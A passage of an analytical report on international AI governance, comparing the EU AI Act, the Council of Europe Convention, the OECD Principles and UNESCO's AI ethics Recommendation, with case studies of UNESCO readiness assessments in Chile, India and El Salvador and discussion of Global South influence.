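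The treaty takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which starts with the fifth ratification. Even if four more signatories had ratified the day after that register entry, the treaty could not have taken effect before 1 February 2027. Some websites wrongly give 2025 as the year of entry into force.

No EU member state appears individually on the register. The EU joined as a bloc, and its agreements also bind its members within the limits of its powers. In its declaration, the EU undertook to apply the Convention's principles and obligations to private actors "through the implementation of" the Act, and added that other EU laws may contribute. In the EU, the Convention is therefore backed by regulators who can fine companies, which it lacks elsewhere.

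It also ties the EU's promise to the Act's timetable. Less than two months after ratifying the Convention, the EU adopted the law that postponed the high-risk rules. If the Convention takes effect in 2027, the EU may for a time have to rely on the Act's bans and transparency rules, and on other laws such as data protection law, to show that it is addressing the risks from companies' hiring or credit systems.

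### One scoring scheme in three countries

Suppose a city uses AI to combine residents' parking fines, noise complaints and social media posts into a score, and puts people with low scores at the back of the queue for public housing. The legal position depends heavily on where the city is.

#### France

All four texts are relevant in France, but the Act determines whether the city's scheme is legal. Since February 2025 it has banned scoring people over time on their social behaviour or personal characteristics if the score leads to unfavourable treatment that is either in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to the behaviour. Parking fines and social media posts have little to do with housing, so the city's scheme would almost certainly be illegal. But a city that denied new parking permits to people with many unpaid fines would probably not break the ban.

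The responsible French authority could order the city to stop. Residents could complain to that authority or rely on the ban in court. The company that supplied the system would risk the highest tier of fines, while any fine for the city would depend on French rules about public bodies. If the supplier had built the system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office would deal with the supplier and the French authority with the city.

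The other texts add little in practice. Paragraph 26 of the Recommendation advises against social scoring and does not attach the Act's conditions. The OECD Principles cover fairness and human rights in general terms, but neither text is binding. The Convention would bind France through the EU once it is in force.

#### Japan

The Act does not apply to a Japanese city that scores its own residents, unless someone uses the results in the EU. Japan has accepted the OECD Principles, under which residents should be able to challenge a harmful output. It is also a member of UNESCO, so paragraph 26 of the Recommendation applies too, but neither text gives anyone the power to stop the city.

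Japan signed the Convention on 11 February 2025 but had not ratified it by late October 2026. If Japan ratifies it and the treaty takes effect, the city will count as a public authority. The treaty would give residents a right to an effective complaint procedure, and an independent Japanese body would oversee compliance. Japan would have to assess the need for a ban if it considered such scoring incompatible with human rights, but it could decide that the scoring is compatible. For now, only Japanese authorities and courts could end the scheme, under Japanese law.

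#### Kenya

Of the four texts, only the Recommendation applies in Kenya. Kenya is not among the known adherents to the OECD Principles. Because it took no part in negotiating the Convention, it can join only by invitation after the treaty enters into force, and the invitation requires the unanimous consent of the parties.

The Act would probably not help even if a European company had built the system, because its ban covers only systems that providers sell or put into service in the EU, or whose output people use there. The Recommendation's provision on exporters goes further, but UNESCO can't enforce it against the company, and it can't enforce paragraph 26 against the city. Residents would have to turn to Kenya's courts and its data protection authority. They could cite paragraph 26, which their government accepted in 2021, but they would need a basis in Kenyan law to win.

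## 2022 to 2026: how the Recommendation has been used and who remains a member

Kenyans cannot enforce the Recommendation, but their government could use it to write better laws. UNESCO launched two tools for that purpose on 13 December 2022, at its first Global Forum on the Ethics of AI in Prague. A readiness assessment reviews a country's laws, institutions and capacity, and an ethical impact assessment examines the likely effects of a single AI system.

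### Azoulay's call to "walk the talk"

In March 2023, sixteen months after adopting the Recommendation, UNESCO called on governments to implement it fully and immediately. "The world needs stronger ethical rules for artificial intelligence," Azoulay said in a statement printed by Robotics and Automation News (2023). She added that it was "high time to implement the strategies and regulations at national level".

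UNESCO added that the Recommendation already provides all the necessary safeguards, Fox News reported. This was an overstatement, because the Recommendation only describes safeguards, and governments have to create them through laws, regulators and complaint procedures. Azoulay would not have needed to appeal to governments if most had already done so.

At the second forum, in Kranj, Slovenia, in 2024, eight technology companies signed a letter promising to apply the Recommendation. UNESCO's press release, *AI Ethics*, quotes Azoulay describing this as "the same concrete commitment" that UNESCO had obtained from its member states. It also claims that the agreement "compels" the companies to play their full part in guaranteeing human rights. But UNESCO, unlike regulators under the Act, cannot fine a company that breaks its promise. The member states' commitment is also voluntary, so Azoulay's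 comparison is accurate in that respect, though she probably did not intend it that way.

She made the most ambitious claim about results in her preface to a 2025 UNESCO brochure, where she wrote that in 2024 UNESCO had helped 60 member states integrate the Recommendation's principles into national legislation and policies. A few pages later, the brochure describes 60 countries as working with UNESCO "to assess and enhance their national AI policies". The second claim is safer because a country can assess its policies without changing any law.

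UNESCO organised a session at the Paris AI summit in February 2025 for ministers from countries including Peru, Cambodia, Côte d'Ivoire, Nigeria and Rwanda, according to the Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Participates in UNESCO Discussions on AI Readiness* (2025). The summit statement, which CNW (2025) distributed, mentioned the Recommendation among existing multilateral initiatives. More than 2,700 people from 90 countries attended UNESCO's third Global Forum in Bangkok that June, according to IRCAI's *UNESCO publishes official proceedings from the Global Forum* (2026).

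In these statements, Azoulay still based her case on how many states had adopted the Recommendation and, increasingly, on how many were using it. She did not directly compare it with the OECD Principles, the Act or the Convention in any of the statements.

### How a readiness assessment works

UNESCO's staff, guided by a group of experts, broke the Recommendation down into more concrete indicators, as UNESCO's *Readiness assessment methodology* explains. The assessment itself has four main steps, according to Indice Latam's *RAM Methodology*:

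1. UNESCO and the government form a national team and hire local consultants.
2. Officials answer a questionnaire on five dimensions of the country's position: legal, social and cultural, economic, scientific and educational, and technical.
3. The team holds workshops with companies, universities and civil society groups to add what officials may have missed.
4. UNESCO publishes a report with findings and policy recommendations. The government then decides what to do with them.

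About 50 countries were taking part in UNESCO's AI readiness assessment in 2024, and over 70 were by November 2025, according to a paper that UNESCO (2025) submitted to a UN commission on science and technology. Digital Watch's *Kazakhstan launches UNESCO AI readiness assessment initiative* reports that Kazakhstan has since begun its own assessment. These totals include countries that have only just started, so they don't show how many have finished.

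The UN paper gives examples of the findings. In Kenya, 17% of people in rural areas had internet access, compared with 44% in towns, and most of the country's nine data centres were in Nairobi. In South Africa, only 15% of the population had basic computer skills, compared with a global average of about 44%. Indonesia spent 0.2% of its GDP on research and development. Much of this was probably available from ordinary statistics, but the finding from Senegal is more specific to AI. Farming and environmental models trained only on data from urban, French-speaking areas worked poorly in rural areas or in local languages. A ministry could respond by paying for better data.

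Donors pay for much of this work. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American charity, has funded assessments in 15 countries over three projects, Japan has funded 24, and the European Commission is supporting 18. Even allowing for some overlap, these are a large share of the 70, so donors have considerable influence over where assessments take place and whether anyone returns later to check on progress.

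The ethical impact assessment has a shorter record. The European Commission's project is testing it alongside the readiness assessment. According to ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* (2024), UNESCO is studying in another project how public bodies supervise AI in the EU and elsewhere, and what the tool could contribute. The report also describes a network of experts that UNESCO has set up to help governments use both tools. These pilots and studies do not show that any government has changed or abandoned an AI system because of an ethical impact assessment, which would be the real test of the tool.

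### Chile from assessment to law

Chile was the first country to complete a readiness assessment, and UNESCO has held it up as an example to others. The government wanted to update its 2021 national AI policy. UNESCO hired a Chilean consultancy, Foresight, which worked with the science ministry. A commission from several ministries filled in the questionnaire, and 300 people attended workshops in six regions. The process took less than a year.

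The report found that Chile had very fast internet but a wide gap in who could use it. High-speed fixed networks reached 70% in urban areas and 10% in rural ones in 2022, according to UNESCO. Chile spent only 0.34% of GDP on research and development. Among people with AI skills, men outnumbered women by more than two to one. Ministries coordinated poorly on data, had no policy on AI and the environment, and knew little about how AI affected children, women and sexual minorities.

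UNESCO recommended regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision, and stronger laws on data protection and cybersecurity. It also proposed AI strategies for municipalities, a working group on culture and a specialised body to oversee AI policy.

In May 2024, the government published an updated AI policy and sent Congress a bill that would regulate AI systems by level of risk. According to Indice Latam, the updated policy incorporated all of the assessment's recommendations.

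UNESCO deserves part of the credit for the policy. Aisén Etcheverry, then science minister, called its recommendations "invaluable in focusing efforts" and said they had helped with cultural and social impacts, ethical principles and transparency. Both she and José Guridi, the consultant who praised the process, had reasons to speak well of it, since her ministry had taken part and UNESCO had hired his firm. But Guridi also said the assessment had coincided with the policy update, so Chile would probably have revised its policy anyway, and UNESCO influenced its content.

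The case for crediting UNESCO with the bill is much weaker. Etcheverry said that the bill used the assessment's findings and matched the Recommendation's principles. But the bill sorts AI systems into levels of risk, as the EU's Act does and the Recommendation does not. Corvalán's *Las advertencias que asoman con el giro del gobierno en la ley* (2026) also dates the original legislative proposal to 2023.

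Chile's next government took the same view of the bill. Ximena Lincolao, science minister under President José Antonio Kast, called it incongruous and said it was based on European law, which focuses on preventing risks and banning uses. She planned to replace the whole text with one that drew on the United States or Singapore and encouraged investment, according to T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026). Experts told Corvalán that it would be difficult to cut bureaucracy without leaving people's rights unprotected. The bill was still moving through the Senate in November 2026, as CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas* reports, two and a half years after the previous government sent it to Congress.

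Chile's new data protection law may also be delayed. The country passed the law and created an agency to enforce it, in line with UNESCO's advice. But in October 2026 a Senate committee unanimously backed a proposal to delay the law by a year, to December 2027, to give companies and public bodies more time to adapt, according to Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026).

Even in Chile, UNESCO's model country, the assessment led to a better-informed policy document, but a change of government put the legislation in doubt. The Recommendation gave Chile no reason to keep to its original plan, because a government can follow the Recommendation with strict rules, light rules or none.

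### Assessments in India and El Salvador

India published its assessment in February 2026, after eighteen months of work and consultations with more than 600 people. The report found that India had about 16% of the world's AI talent and had made progress with AI in several languages. It also called for stronger legal frameworks, better coordination between national and regional authorities, and measures to keep AI from widening social inequalities, according to CADE's *UNESCO and India release AI readiness assessment at India AI Impact Summit*. Ten months after publication, it is too early to expect new laws in response.

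El Salvador's report was more flattering. It presented the country's data protection and cybersecurity laws as a regional strength, and the government set out related priorities in its 2026 AI strategy, as Digital Watch's *UNESCO assessment supports ethical AI roadmap in El Salvador* describes. UNESCO produced the report with El Salvador's national AI agency. Working with the government being assessed is a weakness in the method, but UNESCO needs the government's help to get the information. The reports on Chile and India show that this cooperation does not always prevent criticism.

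### What governments and researchers report

Member states also have to report to UNESCO on what they have done about the Recommendation. In an early working document, UNESCO expected these reports about every four years. Even a high response rate would prove little by itself, because each government describes its own conduct.

Governments have spoken briefly and favourably about the Recommendation at other meetings. Gabriel Ariza Cera, from Colombia's national commission for UNESCO, told one workshop that his country had already built it into its strategies and policies, according to iMOVE's *Implementation of UNESCO Recommendation on Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. At UNESCO's Executive Board in October 2025, Haiti, speaking for Latin America and the Caribbean, reported progress in using the recommendations on AI ethics, and Albania said UNESCO had authority and real impact on the subject.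 Digital Watch's *UNESCO Executive Board* (2025) records both comments but does not identify any laws that had changed.

*Global Index on Responsible AI* (Adeleke, Adams et al., 2026), a country ranking based largely on the Recommendation, provides better evidence. It turns the values and policy areas of the Recommendation and related texts into 38 indicators. The researchers look for evidence that a government has carried out its policies as well as written them, and they deduct points from governments that use AI systems with unacceptable risks.

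In the index's 2026 edition, national frameworks in the Global South covered an average of 4.7 topics, up from 2.5 in the first edition. In richer countries the average rose from 8.2 to 11.1. But the researchers found evidence of implementation in only 55% of the cases where a framework was active, and in 45% of those in the Global South. The average country scored about 35 out of 100, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *Artificial intelligence (AI) is Advancing Faster Than Governments Can Protect People*.

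The growth in poorer countries is what one would expect if UNESCO's work were helping, but it doesn't prove that it did, because the index counts a policy whether its ideas came from UNESCO, the EU or no particular source. Adeleke and colleagues also have no indicator for international cooperation, one of the Recommendation's eleven policy areas, so the index cannot show whether rich countries have met the "responsibility of solidarity" they accepted in 2021.

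### The United States leaves again

Many countries have had little access to AI talks outside the United Nations. The UN Secretary-General's advisory body on AI reportedly counted 118 countries in 2024 that belonged to none of the non-UN initiatives it had sampled. A number that large is plausible, since fewer than 50 countries have accepted the OECD Principles. Most of the 118 are UNESCO members, so the Recommendation is one of the few international texts on AI that their governments had a chance to shape. This is the strongest evidence for Azoulay's claim that UNESCO offered something the other organisations did not.

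The United States was an observer at the 2021 negotiations and rejoined UNESCO in July 2023. Two years later the Trump administration announced that it would leave again, accusing UNESCO of bias against Israel and of promoting divisive social and cultural causes. The withdrawal takes effect on 31 December 2026, and one other state leaves on the same day, according to Noovo Info's *L’UNESCO peut être un «modérateur» dans le «débat global» sur l’IA* (2026). That state is Nicaragua, which announced its withdrawal in May 2025.

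The United States will have been a member of UNESCO for about three and a half of the Recommendation's first five years. It remains a member of the OECD, whose principles it has accepted, and it has signed the Convention without ratifying it. UNESCO will keep more than 190 members, including China, but it will have no regular channel to the US government, which has the most direct authority over companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

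The departure changes little in law, because the Recommendation never bound the United States. The practical effect is mainly financial. At the Executive Board meeting of October 2025, Germany said that UNESCO would have to deliver more efficiently with less money. The United Kingdom, Argentina and the African group supported a budget with no nominal growth. Saint Lucia asked the next Director-General to seek donations without conditions, since money earmarked for particular projects can unbalance the organisation's work. The readiness assessments depend heavily on earmarked money.

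Membership is also an imperfect measure of support. At the same meeting, Argentina, which is staying in UNESCO, dissociated itself from all references to climate change and gender. The Recommendation has chapters on gender and the environment, both of which Argentina's government had accepted in 2021.

### El-Enany's narrower claim

Khaled El-Enany of Egypt succeeded Azoulay in late 2025. He told AFP, in an interview published by Noovo Info, that AI and science had taken up more of his speeches, travel and conferences than almost anything else. He warned that AI could get out of control "if we don't intervene", and said that UNESCO was working with more than 80 governments to prepare for it.

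He proposed that UNESCO act as a "moderator" in the global debate, since it talks to states, universities and the largest AI companies. That is more modest than Azoulay's statement in 2021 that the world needed rules and that the Recommendation was a major answer. It is also easier to defend, because a moderator must be able to bring people together and UNESCO can. More than 60 ministers and international representatives attended its fourth ethics forum, in Riyadh in September 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Saudi Arabia, UNESCO, ICAIRE Call for Stronger International Cooperation on AI Ethics* (2026). But moderating is harder now that the United States has left the organisation.

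The Riyadh forum also showed how much looser the idea of common rules had become. Abdullah Alghamdi, head of the Saudi data and AI authority, said that countries should share principles but fit policies to their own priorities and cultures, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). His position comes close to the "pick-and-choose" approach that Azoulay criticised in 2018, although some local variation is sensible.

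### Has wide membership given poorer countries influence?

Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, argue that poorer countries still have little say. By the "Global Majority" they mean marginalised countries in Africa, Asia, Latin America, the Caribbean and Oceania. They say that American and Chinese companies control the key infrastructure and research, while the United States and the EU lead on regulation. Other countries then come under pressure to copy rules such as the EU AI Act, which may not suit their economies or their capacity to enforce them. They add that the OECD Principles are gaining ground without the participation of most of these countries.

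This is a serious problem for Azoulay's argument, because UNESCO's wide membership does not address the main causes. A vote in the General Conference gives a country no computing power, no researchers and no large market that companies fear losing. Only 27% of people in low-income countries use the internet. Chile's experience fits the same pattern, as one government drew on European law and the next preferred American and Singaporean models.

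National bills in Africa also show little influence from UNESCO. Okolo and Raji found that a leading Nigerian bill covers human rights, transparency and fairness but has no provisions on sustainability or inclusive growth. Sustainability is one of the Recommendation's ten principles, and Nigeria was among the states that adopted the Recommendation. Critics of a 2023 Kenyan bill say it lacks effective means of enforcement.

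There is some evidence on the other side. The African Union, which has 55 members, adopted a continental AI strategy in July 2024. It lists its own risks, including environmental damage and threats to African values, and draws on ubuntu, the philosophy that also shaped paragraph 23 of the Recommendation. About 13 African countries had national strategies or draft policies by July 2025. African governments and experts wrote the continental strategy for African conditions, which is closer to real influence than attending a conference. But the strategy is non-binding, and Okolo and Raji credit the African Union and its experts for it, though UNESCO may have helped by giving such ideas international standing three years earlier.

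UNESCO has given poorer countries a part in writing international norms and, through the assessments, has given some of them practical help, but it has not given them a comparable part in building AI or in setting the rules that large companies must obey. Azoulay asked for African participation "upstream" in 2018. Eight years later her successor, El-Enany, was still describing the same gap, saying in his AFP interview that everyone wants the new technology but not everyone takes part in making it.
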